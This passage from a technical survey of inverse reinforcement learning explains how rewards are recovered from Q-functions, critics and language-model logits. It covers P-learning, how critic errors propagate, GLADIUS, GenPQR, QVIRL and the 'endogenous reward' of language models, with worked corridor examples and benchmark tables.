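where α is a small step size. Letcher and colleagues prove that the updates converge. If M has full rank, meaning that the goals supply as many independent equations as there are states, the result does not depend on the starting guess, and with exact Q-values it is the true P. Otherwise, whatever the equations leave open keeps its starting value. A wrong guess about those probabilities therefore survives training without raising the error.

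For large tasks, P-learning samples next states instead of listing them. Squaring the error from a single sampled next state would introduce the variance bias described earlier, so P-learning draws two independent next states and multiplies their errors. The second draw takes little extra work because both states come from the model. Doing the same while training a critic would require taking the same action twice from the same state of the environment.

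### How many goals are enough

In one example, an agent chooses between two actions that lead to states it can never leave. One action leads to a state that pays 1 at every step, and the other leads with equal probability to a state that pays 0 or a state that pays 2 at every step. Both actions have the same Q-value, so a critic for this reward contains no information about which action has the random outcome.

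Changing the discount or the policy does not help, because the two actions are always equally good on average. Letcher and colleagues use a similar example to prove that, in some tasks, the Q-values for one reward do not determine the dynamics, even if they are known for every policy and every discount. When recovering a reward, by contrast, a second discount can supply the missing information. A second goal that gave reward only in the middle state would solve the problem here, because the gamble would be worth nothing for that goal.

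The number of goals that Letcher and colleagues need depends on how random the task is:

| Type of task | Goals that are enough |
|---|---|
| Finite, deterministic | 1 |
| Finite, at most N possible next states per action, which the analyst knows | N − 1 |
| Finite, at most N possible next states per action, which the analyst does not know | 2N − 1 |
| Finite, any transitions | As many as there are states |

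These results hold for almost all reward functions, meaning that a reward drawn at random from a continuous distribution works with probability 1. Rewards that people design are often exceptions. For example, a reward for reaching a single goal in a maze may not reveal even deterministic dynamics. Letcher and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the reward before training, which makes ties between states practically impossible.

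For continuous states with random transitions, their proofs require goals that cover a whole region. They also require the policy to be the same for every goal, whereas most agents trained on many goals use a policy that depends on the goal.

### Experiments with P-learning

FourRooms is a grid of 68 cells in four connected rooms. Letcher and colleagues extracted its dynamics from trained agents, then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model and tested them on goals the original agents had never seen.

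- With deterministic moves and a noisy reward, one goal gave an exact model.
- In a windy version, where half of all moves go sideways, four goals gave policies within about 1% of the best possible return.
- In a version with four cells that teleport the agent to a random place in the opposite room, 20 goals gave policies within about 0.1% of the best return.

The windy result agrees with the theory, because the analysts specified that each move could end in at most five cells. The teleporting result is better than the theory's guarantee, which requires 68 goals. One likely reason is that most moves in that version are still deterministic. The program also required non-negative probabilities, which rules out many solutions that the linear equations alone would allow.

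Reacher is a simulated two-joint arm with continuous states. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on only four goals, each a target position for the fingertip. The Q-values were poor, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57 against the true ones, but the dynamics that P-learning extracted from them had a normalised error of only 0.00012.

A critic with inaccurate Q-values can still contain an accurate model of the dynamics. Inferring the next state depends on how Q(s,a) relates to the value of the state that follows, so errors that both share mostly cancel. If every Q-value were too high by the same amount e, Q(s,a) − γV(s′) would be off by only (1 − γ)e, which is a hundredth of e at the discount of 0.99 that these agents used. Real errors are less uniform, but they are probably similar in neighbouring states.

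The figure of 0.00012 may also make the extraction look better than it was. The network predicts the change from the current state, and initially it predicts almost none. An arm moves little in one step, so this initial prediction could already have a low normalised error.

The planning tests are more convincing. Policies trained inside the extracted model did almost as well as the best possible policies on three new goals: a point twice as far away as the training targets, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular rotation speed, which no training goal had rewarded. Across 42 network sizes, agents that performed better contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error.

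Letcher and colleagues trained two agents on MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. One agent was trained on target positions and the other on target speeds. The dynamics models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with different goals can learn similar models. But it also means the models share most of their errors, which may come from the extraction method, since both used the same network and settings. Agreement between two extracted models is therefore weak evidence that either is accurate.

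P-learning needs access to Q-values, and Letcher and colleagues have not tested it on very large environments or on tasks where the agent sees only part of the state.

### Why a Q-function cannot determine both

The Bellman equation gives one condition for each state and action, so an analyst who knows neither the reward nor the dynamics can trade one against the other. The corridor's Q-value of 0.81 for staying in A has at least three exact explanations:

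| Where staying in A leads | Reward for staying in A |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| B | −0.09 |
| T | 0.81 |

The assumed discount also changes the recovered reward, and an error in it can cancel an error in the assumed dynamics. If we assumed that γ was 0.81 and that staying in A led to B, the recovered reward would be 0.81 − 0.81 × 1 = 0, which is correct even though both assumptions are wrong.

Q-functions for more goals do not remove this freedom if their rewards are also unknown, even if we know that every reward depends only on the state. If we change the next-state probabilities in some state by the same amounts for every action, then for each goal, E[V(s′)] also changes by the same amount for every action. Changing that goal's reward in that state can cancel this effect and leave every Q-value unchanged.

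With a trained critic, the analyst can usually avoid this problem by running the environment or reading its logs, because transitions show the dynamics independently of the reward. Watching a person act in the real world, however, does not show what they expected to happen. Reddy and colleagues note that their method could in principle estimate a person's beliefs without known rewards, but that in practice the correct beliefs were usually too hard to learn this way.

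## How errors in the critic become errors in the reward

Even with the right dynamics, discount and bootstrap rule, the inversion is exact only for an exact Q-function, and trained critics always have some error. Suppose a critic outputs Q(s,a) + e(s,a), where Q is the true Q-function of a fixed policy and e is the error. Its value for the next state is then off by the average of e over the policy's actions there. Putting both into the inverse Bellman operator gives

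r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) = e(s,a) − γE[e(s′,a′)],

where the expectation covers the next state and the policy's next action. The reward error is therefore the critic's error now minus the discounted error one step later. It is also the Bellman residual with its sign reversed. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, derive the same formula and call this quantity the Bellman error, so their measurements of it double as measurements of how well the inversion works.

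### How large the error can get

If no Q-value is off by more than ε, the first term is at most ε and the second at most γε, so

|r̂ − r| ≤ (1 + γ)ε.

The bound also holds for the maximum and the soft value, because neither enlarges an error in the Q-values. Kang proves this step for the soft value.

Even when the critic's error grows by a factor of less than 2, the result can be large relative to the rewards, because Q-values are usually much larger than rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and R and γ = 0.99, values can reach 100R. A critic accurate to 1% of that range can be off by R, and its recovered rewards can then be off by 1.99R, about twice the largest possible reward. Guaranteeing a reward to within a tenth of R would require a critic accurate to about 0.05% of the range.

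How close the reward error comes to this worst case depends on the pattern of errors in the Q-values. A uniform error c produces a reward error of only (1 − γ)c, as noted for P-learning, but errors that alternate between +c and −c in successive states produce reward errors of magnitude (1 + γ)c, or 1.99c at γ = 0.99. Fujimoto and colleagues compare a critic that is 1 too high everywhere with one whose errors are randomly +1 or −1. Both critics have the same absolute value error, but the average absolute reward error is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second.

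In the middle of a task, similar errors in neighbouring states partly cancel because the inversion subtracts one from the other. At the last step, there is no second error to subtract because the value of a terminal state is exactly zero. The whole error c goes into that step's reward, which in many tasks is the only reward.

### Errors in the corridor

Suppose a critic for the corridor overrates both actions in B by 0.05 and is otherwise exact. With the maximum rule, V(B) becomes 1.05, and the inversion gives:

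| Action | True Q | Critic's Q | True reward | r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go in A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.045 |
| stay in A | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| go in B | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 1.05 |
| stay in B | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.005 |

The recovered reward for going in A is wrong, even though the critic's Q-value for that action is right, because the critic's value for the next state is wrong.

Shaping with Φ(B) = −0.05 would produce the same four errors. In general, an error shared by all actions in a state acts like a shaping term, so it changes the rewards but not the behaviour they produce. An engineer who uses the critic only to choose actions has no reason to correct such an error, and good performance does not show that the critic is free of it. But errors that differ between the actions in a state change the advantages and can change the best action.

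The bootstrap rule determines how far an error in one action's value spreads. Suppose the critic overrates only staying in B, again by 0.05. With the maximum rule, going still has the higher value, so V(B) stays at 1 and only the reward for staying in B is wrong, at 0.05. If the critic overrates staying by 0.2 instead, staying has the higher value and V(B) rises to 1.1. The recovered rewards are 0.11 for staying in B and −0.09 for going in A.

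With the soft value, an error in any action's Q-value affects V(s′). The error in V(s′) is the logarithm of the average of exp(e) under the softmax policy, where e is the error in each action's Q-value. When errors are small, this is close to the average of e. For the soft agent, which stays in B 78% of the time, overrating that action by 0.05 raises V(B) by 0.039 and lowers the recovered reward for the go action in A by 0.035.

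Both rules also turn random errors into a systematic bias. If two actions are tied and each has an independent error of +0.1 or −0.1, equally likely, at least one of them is too high three times out of four, so the maximum is 0.05 too high on average. At γ = 0.9, the recovered reward for actions that lead to this state will then be 0.045 too low on average, unless the Q-values of those actions are inflated to match.

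### Accurate rewards from inaccurate values

A low Bellman residual means an accurate recovered reward. It does not mean that the critic's values are accurate. Moving a term in the error formula to the other side gives

e(s,a) = [r̂(s,a) − r(s,a)] + γE[e(s′,a′)].

The critic's error satisfies the Bellman equation with the reward error in place of the reward, so it is the discounted total of all the reward errors from that step on. A reward error of 0.01 at every step is hard to notice, but at γ = 0.99 it makes every value wrong by 1. Errors that alternate between +1 and −1 mostly cancel. Fujimoto and colleagues show that if the average absolute residual is 1 at this discount, the average absolute error in the values can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. In a test on a single recorded run of Half-Cheetah, different training methods came close to both ends of this range.

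They also compared two ways of training a critic to evaluate an expert policy in five simulated robot tasks. Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) adjusts both Q(s,a) and Q(s′,a′) to reduce the squared residual. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) adjusts only Q(s,a) and computes Q(s′,a′) from a frozen earlier copy of the network, which is closer to how most deep reinforcement learning works. The training data came from the expert itself or from versions of it that took increasingly many random actions. All five tasks are deterministic, so the mean squared residual on the test transitions equals the mean squared error of the recovered reward. The value errors below are expressed as a share of the expert's average true value.

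| Task and noise in the data | BRM, squared reward error | BRM, value error | FQE, squared reward error | FQE, value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, none | 0.96 | 3% | 38.96 | 3% |
| Half-Cheetah, 0.1 | 2.02 | 36% | 1,375.71 | 13% |
| Half-Cheetah, 0.5 | 0.09 | 50% | 144.04 | 25% |
| Humanoid, none | 1.11 | 6% | 45.58 | 2% |
| Humanoid, 0.5 | 0.07 | 63% | 483.69 | 10% |

On all 25 datasets with noise, FQE estimated values more accurately than BRM, but inverting BRM's Q-function gave more accurate rewards. Choosing the critic with the more accurate values would therefore have produced the less accurate rewards.

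BRM's low reward errors are less impressive than they look, because its training loss is the squared difference between the recovered and logged rewards. Minimizing that loss amounts to fitting a reward model to the logs, which does not require a critic. The FQE results are more relevant to inverting an ordinary critic, and they are discouraging. A few very bad transitions may account for much of a mean squared error, but the table gives no reason to assume that a critic with accurate values will yield accurate rewards.

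FQE fits Q(s,a) to the reward plus the discounted value from a frozen copy of the network. Subtracting the frozen copy's discounted value from Q(s,a) should therefore give a result closer to the reward than subtracting the current network's. This only works if the engineer saved both networks.

### Rewards outside the training data

Training reduces the Bellman residual only for the transitions in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the data lack even one state-action pair that the policy would reach from them, infinitely many wrong value functions satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the data. The network can output any value for the missing pair, and the Q-values of the pairs leading to it can adjust to satisfy the equation.

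Suppose nobody ever tried staying in B, and the corridor's critic happens to output 2 for that action instead of the true value, 0.9. With the maximum rule, V(B) becomes 2. Training passes this value back to A, where going becomes worth 1.8 and staying 1.62. The values of both states are now about double their true values, and an agent that acts on them will stay in B forever.

The recovered rewards are much more accurate than the Q-values. The reward is 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0 for going in A, 1.62 − 0.9 × 1.8 = 0 for staying in A, and 1 for going in B. All three are correct, because training raised each Q-value by as much as the discounted value of the next state. Only the untried action's reward is wrong, at 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2. Overestimated values therefore have little effect on the recovered rewards of actions in the data, provided that training has run long enough to propagate them backward.

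No data supports the 0.2 for the untried action. An analyst who did not know this might conclude that the designers rewarded the agent for waiting. A recovered reward should therefore come with a count of how often the training data contained that action in similar states. The count matters most for critics trained on a fixed dataset, because an agent that can still act would soon try staying in B and correct the mistake.

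The opposite failure can also happen. If the critic had the correct value of 0.9 for going in A but output 0 for both actions in B, going in A would appear to earn 0.9. A correct Q-value gives a correct reward only if the next state's value is also correct or the errors cancel.

### Noise and bias from sampled next states

When transitions are random, an analyst who has only a log must estimate E[V(s′)] from the recorded next states. Using one next state gives a reward estimate that is right on average but noisy, and its square is too large on average by γ²Var[V(s′)]. A training method that minimises these squares, as IQ-Learn's penalty does, can reduce this excess by making V(s′) vary less.

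In a simple example, an unrewarded action leads with equal probability to a good state or a bad state. The task ends one step later, with a reward of 1 from the good state and 0 from the bad one, so these are also the states' true values. Training by Bellman residual minimization (BRM) on single transitions, with γ = 0.9 and unlimited data, gives them values of 0.78 and 0.22. These values add error at the last step but lower the total loss by narrowing the gap between the values of the two possible next states. Inverting this critic gives last-step rewards of 0.78 and 0.22 instead of 1 and 0.

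Researchers call this the double-sampling problem. P-learning solves it by drawing a second next state from its model, but a log seldom contains one. FQE and Q-learning avoid the bias by holding the next value fixed during each update, so they can't reduce the loss by changing how much that value varies.

### GLADIUS

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, correct the bias without a second sample. Their method, GLADIUS, works from behaviour alone and assumes a softmax agent with an anchor action whose reward is known. It trains a Q-network on two losses at once:

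- the negative log-probability of the agent's recorded actions, which determines the differences between Q-values in each state
- the squared Bellman residual for the anchor action only, which determines their level

Neither loss contains an unknown reward.

The second loss would have the double-sampling bias. To remove it, GLADIUS also trains a network of the kind described earlier, ζ(s,a), which predicts V(s′) from the state and action. The mean squared error of the best such prediction is exactly the variance of V(s′), so the method subtracts

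γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s,a))²

from the squared single-transition residual. In the example with the good and bad states, this removes the term that pulled the two values together, and the minimum moves back to 1 and 0. Training alternates between improving ζ for the current Q and improving Q for the current ζ. At the end, the reward is

r̂(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a),

so the same network that corrects the bias also replaces the model of the dynamics. In deterministic tasks the variance is zero and the correction is unnecessary.

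Kang and colleagues prove that training reaches the global optimum even though the combined loss is not convex in the network's weights. The squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps and 1/N with N transitions. The proof requires that the network can represent the true Q-function and that its outputs can be adjusted nearly independently of each other. Linear models with enough data meet the second condition, and sufficiently large smooth networks meet it with high probability, but a network of ordinary size may not.

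The main test is a simulated version of Rust's bus-engine problem. In each period, a manager either maintains an engine, at a cost equal to its mileage level, or replaces it at a cost of 5. If the manager maintains the engine, its mileage rises by one to four levels at random. The discount factor is 0.95, and the data contain 100 decisions per bus. The table gives the recovered reward's percentage error, averaged over the manager's decisions.

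| Method | Knows the dynamics and the form of the reward | 50 buses | 1,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLADIUS | No | 3.44% | 0.52% |
| Rust's original method | Yes | 3.62% | 0.71% |
| ML-IRL | Yes | 3.62% | 0.64% |
| SAmQ | No | 4.92% | 1.55% |
| Behavioural cloning | No | 80.55% | 72.17% |
| IQ-Learn | No | 114.13% | 112.98% |

GLADIUS matched methods that started with far more information, but the gaps between the first three rows are smaller than their standard errors, and the anchor may have helped GLADIUS. It recovers a replacement cost of 5.00 at every mileage, even where there was only one replacement to learn from, so replacement was presumably the anchor action. If so, nearly half of the average in the 50-bus experiment would come from a reward that GLADIUS already had, because replacements make up 443 of the 1,000 tabulated decisions.

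The lack of an anchor is also a better explanation for IQ-Learn's errors in the last row than the paper's, which is that IQ-Learn does not enforce the Bellman equation. Any reward from the inverse Bellman operator satisfies that equation, as Kang acknowledges in the later lecture note. Without an anchor, IQ-Learn's penalty determined which reward it recovered, so more data did not help.

The rewards for maintenance give a clearer picture of GLADIUS's accuracy:

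| Mileage level | Recorded maintenance decisions (50 buses) | True reward | r̂ from 50 buses | r̂ from 1,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | −1 | −1.07 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 43 | −3 | −3.11 | −2.97 |
| 5 | 8 | −5 | −4.88 | −4.97 |
| 7 | 1 | −7 | −8.41 | −6.77 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | −13.68 | −9.36 |

With 50 buses, the reward is accurate up to about level 5 and then drifts, until it is off by more than a third at a level where the records show no maintenance. Rust's method gets −9.65 there because it assumes cost rises linearly with mileage. The percentage errors in the earlier table hide this drift because they weight each mileage by how often it occurs. An economist who wants to predict what would happen if engines had to run longer needs the reward to be accurate at the rare mileages.

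In a harder version of the experiment, Kang and colleagues added irrelevant variables to the state without marking them as irrelevant. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's error grew from 1.24% with two such variables to 11.35% with 100. Even ten variables give about 10¹³ states, too many for methods that estimate every transition probability.

### How errors in the policy add up

GenPQR, the method described earlier that evaluates a reference policy μ with the agent's log-probabilities as rewards, comes with a bound on its error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that

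error in r̂ ≤ √C₁ × [error in Q + (1 + γ√C₂/(1 − γ)) × error in log π],

where each error is a root mean square over the states and actions in the data. C₁ is the largest ratio between the probabilities that μ and the agent give to the same action. If μ always takes an anchor that the agent takes at least 10% of the time in every state, C₁ is at most 10. C₂ also measures how well the data cover the states that μ would visit.

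The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because an error in the log-probabilities recurs at every future step of the evaluation. Even with perfect coverage, when C₁ and C₂ are both 1, the bound multiplies these errors by 10 at γ = 0.9 and by 100 at γ = 0.99. Inverting a critic trained on a real reward multiplies the critic's errors by less than 2. The critic's own errors can be large, so its rewards are not always more accurate, but the behavioural route needs very precise log-probabilities.

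In B, the soft agent in the corridor chooses to go about 22% of the time. With staying as the anchor, its exact probabilities give a reward of 1 for leaving. If the estimated probability of going is one percentage point too low, the recovered reward falls to 0.83. Reducing the standard error of that estimate to one percentage point takes about 1,700 observed choices in B.

For GenPQR with FQE, the paper breaks the error down further. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

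√(C₁C₂)/(1 − γ) × [approximation error + √(d_Q/n) + √(d_π/(pn))].

Here n is the number of transitions, d_Q and d_π measure the complexity of the Q-model and the classifier, and p is the smallest probability of any action. The last two terms halve when the amount of data quadruples. If the agent takes some action only 1% of the time, the last term is ten times larger than it would be at p = 1, because the logarithm of a small probability is hard to estimate. The approximation error measures how far the Q-model falls short of representing the results of Bellman updates, and more data does not reduce it.

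Most of the error in the paper's experiments seems to come from something other than a shortage of data. With the anchor in 16% of transitions, going from 200 to 1,000 trajectories lowered GenPQR's mean squared error from 0.91 to 0.76. If limited data had been the main cause, five times as much data should have cut the squared error to about a fifth. The Q-network may have been too simple, or the AIRL policy estimate may have had errors that extra data did not remove.

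### Carrying uncertainty over to the reward

A bound covers the worst case over a whole task, but an analyst would usually prefer an error bar on each recovered reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) provides these error bars with QVIRL, which infers a probability distribution over Q-functions from behaviour and inverts the whole distribution.

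QVIRL assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent, so it uses the maximum rule. For each state and action, a network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a list of numbers that determines how strongly any two Q-values are correlated. If the next state is known, the recovered reward has mean E[Q(s,a)] − γE[V(s′)] and variance

Var[Q(s,a)] − 2γCov[Q(s,a), V(s′)] + γ²Var[V(s′)].

The covariance between Q(s,a) and V(s′) matters because the recovered reward is the difference Q(s,a) − γV(s′), so errors shared by the two terms largely cancel. Suppose each term has a standard deviation of 1 before discounting, and γ = 0.99. The recovered reward then has a standard deviation of 0.01 if the two are perfectly correlated, 0.45 if their correlation is 0.9, and 1.41 if they are independent. Treating the Q-values as independent would therefore greatly overstate the reward's uncertainty where they are strongly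 positively correlated.

One step needs an approximation because the largest of several normally distributed values is not normally distributed. QVIRL uses Charles Clark's 1961 method, which takes the maximum of two values at a time and replaces the result with a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. Training balances giving high probability to the recorded actions against keeping the distribution of rewards close to a prior, which describes what the analyst considered likely beforehand. The prior has a large influence because behaviour cannot determine the shaping potential, no matter how much is recorded.

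Bajgar and colleagues tested the error bars on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps on each. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of states. The figure was 88.8% for ValueWalk, a slower method that samples from the exact distribution, and only 52.1% for AVRIL, an earlier variational method. AVRIL keeps a single estimate of the Q-function and so leaves out most of the uncertainty about it.

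This is strong evidence that the approximations work in small tasks where the model of the agent is right, but not that the intervals were narrow. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states, and elsewhere the method can add little to the prior. The intervals also depend on the assumed prior and on how random the agent's choices are, both of which an analyst studying real people has to guess.

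The extremes of the distribution were less accurate than the middle. The researchers derived cautious policies that maximise the average return over the worst 10% of plausible rewards, and scored them using ValueWalk's distribution. Planning cautiously with ValueWalk raised this worst-case score from 59.9 to 62.1, on a scale where 100 is the best possible return under the true reward. With QVIRL, cautious planning made almost no difference (49.0 and 49.7).

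QVIRL also works in much larger tasks. Learning from raw pixels in Atari games, it scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, close to IQ-Learn's 20.0 and 740. These scores measure the policy, and the reward intervals could not be checked against an exact method. In continuous tasks, QVIRL by default uses a single sampled next state, so the variance formula covers uncertainty about the Q-values but not randomness in the transition. If the Q-values had little uncertainty, QVIRL would give the coin-toss action from earlier a narrow interval around −0.45 or +0.45, although the true reward is 0.

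Error bars can also help decide what data to collect next. On the grids, Bajgar and colleagues used each method to choose the states from which the expert should demonstrate next. QVIRL improved nearly as much as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. On Lunar Lander, choosing starting states by QVIRL's uncertainty worked clearly better than choosing them at random.

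## Reading rewards from language-model logits

A language model assigns a score, called a logit, to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A softmax agent picks actions the same way, with Q-values as the scores. Some researchers therefore treat a model's logits as Q-values and apply the inverse Bellman operator to them, which gives a reward for every token without further training.

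### Text generation as a decision problem

Rafael Rafailov, Joey Hejna and colleagues define the decision problem in *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024). The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the next state. The episode ends when the model outputs an end-of-text token, and the discount is usually 1.

Most of the difficulties with dynamics disappear for language models. The dynamics are known exactly and each action has one outcome, so the single-transition form of the inversion is exact. Text only gets longer, so no state can recur, and each reward has exactly one Q-function even without discounting.

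Write l(s,a) for the logit of token a after text s. The soft value is V(s) = log Σₐ exp l(s,a), and the reward for a token is

r̂(s,a) = l(s,a) − V(s′), with V(s′) = 0 if the token ends the text.

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This holds even for an untrained model, just as the corridor's made-up Q-values fitted a made-up reward. Rafailov and colleagues warn that the reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". They used the result to study how to train a model towards a reward that people endorse.

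### The endogenous reward

Developers usually train a separate reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then use it to train the language model. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that the reward already in an ordinary language model's logits, which they call the endogenous reward, can replace the separate reward model.

The derivation treats the training text as an expert's demonstrations. It follows offline IQ-Learn but omits the penalty on the reward, so the V(s′) terms cancel and the objective becomes the sum of Q(s,a) − V(s) over the demonstrations.

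With logits as Q-values, each term is the log-probability of the next token. Next-token prediction maximises exactly this sum, so the trained logits solve the IRL problem. Since l(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s), the endogenous reward is

r̂(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal demonstrations among the assumptions. Pre-training text is unlikely to meet this assumption because it contains errors and bad advice as well as expertise.

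### What next-token training leaves open

The derivation shows that the trained logits are one solution, but there are many others. Adding 5 to every logit in a state doesn't change the probabilities, so it doesn't change the training loss, but it raises V in that state by 5. The reward for the token that leads to that state therefore falls by 5, and the reward for every token that can follow rises by 5.

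This is potential-based shaping, and Rafailov and colleagues identify the free constant in the logits with the potential. IQ-Learn uses its penalty to choose among rewards that differ only by shaping. The objective of Li and colleagues has no penalty, so it does not distinguish between them. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) notes that any two of the policy, the soft Q-function and the soft value determine the third, but next-token prediction supplies only the policy.

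The values of V in a real model therefore depend on incidental details of training, such as the initial weights and how states share weights. Some developers also penalise the square of V to keep training numerically stable, which pushes V towards zero in every state and the token reward towards the log-probability.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model starts its answer with "Canberra" 30% of the time and "Sydney" 70% of the time. The table gives the token rewards for two sets of logits that both produce these probabilities.

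| Token | Probability | Reward if V = 0 everywhere | Reward if V = 5 after "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.3 | −1.20 | −6.20 |
| end of text after "Canberra" | 0.9 | −0.11 | 4.89 |
| "Sydney" | 0.7 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| end of text after "Sydney" | 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

With the second set of logits, the model seems to assign a negative reward to the word "Canberra" and a positive reward to stopping after it, but nothing in its behaviour supports either conclusion.

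Logits can be genuine Q-values if developers train them that way. *ShiQ* (2025) starts from a loss that is smallest when the logits satisfy the Bellman equation for a given reward. Inverting logits trained with such a loss would recover that reward, up to the Bellman residual, as with any critic trained on a real signal. *Q-SFT* (2024) describes value learning as "very different from traditional next-token prediction" and notes that researchers have usually handled it by adding separate value outputs to the network.

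### The total reward of an answer

Add up the token rewards of an answer that runs from the prompt s₀ to a final state s_H. Each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

total reward = log π(answer | prompt) + V(s₀) − V(s_H).

For a complete answer, V(s_H) = 0, and V(s₀) is the same for all answers to one prompt, so ranking complete answers by total reward is the same as ranking them by likelihood. The undetermined constants don't affect this ranking, but it can be computed from the log-probabilities alone, without the Bellman equation. Li and colleagues derive the formula themselves and cancel V(s₀) in one of their proofs.

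In the example, "Sydney" has a total reward of −0.58 and "Canberra" has −1.31 with either set of logits. "Sydney" is wrong but gets the higher reward because it is a common mistake.

Likelihood also favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.8, an answer of 100 tokens has a log-likelihood of about −22 and one of 200 tokens about −45. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual remedy of dividing by the number of tokens. The normalised score is no longer the sum of the recovered rewards, so the IRL derivation does not justify it.

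During training, a reward at every token can give the model earlier feedback than a single score at the end. But how the total is divided among the tokens depends on V, as the table shows. Scores for unfinished answers also depend on V, because they include −V(s_H), where s_H is the last state reached.

### The discount in the experiments

Li and colleagues reason that earlier tokens influence later ones, so in their experiments they multiply each token's reward by a weight before summing. The weight shrinks by 5% per token, except on one benchmark, where it shrinks by 7% per token until it reaches a floor of 0.03.

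So the method recovers rewards at a discount of 1 and adds them up at 0.95. The values no longer cancel. With γ for the weighting factor and no floor, the score of a complete answer is

Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + V(s₀) − (1 − γ)[V(s₁) + γV(s₂) + γ²V(s₃) + …].

The ranking now differs from a ranking by likelihood, but part of the difference comes from constants that next-token training does not determine. With V = 0 everywhere and γ = 0.95, "Canberra" scores −1.30 and "Sydney" −0.57. If V were −20 after "Canberra", its score would rise to −0.30 and it would rank above "Sydney", even though no probability had changed.

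The discount reduces the penalty on long answers by giving little weight to most of the text. The weights add up to at most 20, and in a long answer the first 60 tokens carry about 95% of the total.

### How well it picks the better answer

On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did about as well as the best trained reward model that Li and colleagues included. The closest thing to a replication found in an October 2026 search is in *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which introduces a new benchmark. It is not independent, because its second author, Yi-Chen Li, is also the first author of *Generalist Reward Models*. Each item in the benchmark has four answers in different styles, with prompts written so that one style fits best. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method chose the right answer.

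| Method | RM-Bench | RMGAP |
|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.2 | 61.3 |
| Same model, asked whether the answer is good | 64.6 | 66.8 |
| Same model, asked for a numerical rating | 44.2 | 43.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a trained reward model | 70.1 | 64.7 |

On RMGAP, asking the same model for a verdict worked better. The best trained reward model there reached 70.0%. Zhou and Li computed the endogenous reward as a discounted sum of log-probabilities, without V, so their result is not evidence for the Bellman part of the method.

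The endogenous reward's accuracy on RM-Bench varied widely by subject. It was right on 84.7% of chat pairs, compared with 71.2% for the best of the four trained models on that subject. It scored lower than the best trained model for each subject on mathematics (56.7% against 62.1%) and code (53.2% against 59.4%). On the pairs the benchmark classes as hard, it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing. This is roughly what one would expect of a likelihood score, because a language model can give a well-phrased wrong solution as high a probability as a correct one.

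Li and colleagues also showed that instructions in the prompt change the reward. The score agreed with academic preferences 76.9% of the time with a prompt for academic writing and 30.4% of the time with a prompt for entertainment. The likelihood of an answer depends on everything before it, so a user can adjust the reward by changing the prompt, without retraining the model.

*TOPReward* (2026) uses a video-language model to judge whether a robot has completed its task, and takes the probability of the answer "True" as the reward. That probability reflects the model's judgement of the robot's behaviour, so it measures quality more directly than the endogenous reward of an answer, which reflects how likely the model is to give that answer.

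### Training a model on its own likelihood

Li and colleagues argue that a model can improve by training on its own endogenous reward, and they prove two bounds to support this. If the model's log-probabilities differ from the expert's by at most ε per token over answers of H tokens, the base model's true reward falls short of the expert's by at most a multiple of H²ε. For the newly trained model, the shortfall is at most a multiple of Hε. They attribute the difference between the bounds to compounding errors, since an imitator's early mistake leads it into unfamiliar states.

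Both results are upper bounds, so the smaller one does not prove that the trained model is better. The comparison also leaves out entropy, although the theorem assumes an expert whose objective includes it. With entropy included, the base model's shortfall is the average, over its own answers, of its log-probability minus the expert's. This is at most Hε, so the base model also has a linear bound.

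A soft agent at temperature 1 would learn nothing from this reward, because the base model is already optimal for it. Li and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why a second round of training would not help. If the objective includes entropy at the original temperature, the argument applies to the first round too.

The reward changes the model only if training gives entropy less weight, and the model then shifts towards its most likely answers. If the objective is the undiscounted endogenous reward minus a penalty, weighted by 0.01, for departing from the base model, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the 101st power of its original probability. In the example, the model would almost always answer "Sydney".

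In the experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. Its average score on five tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8, with the largest gain on Minerva (12.1 to 22.8) and the smallest on AIME 2024 (19.0 to 20.4). The gains are substantial, but the reward would hardly depend on a final answer 300 tokens into a solution, because the discount of 0.95 per token would give that answer a weight of about 0.0000002.

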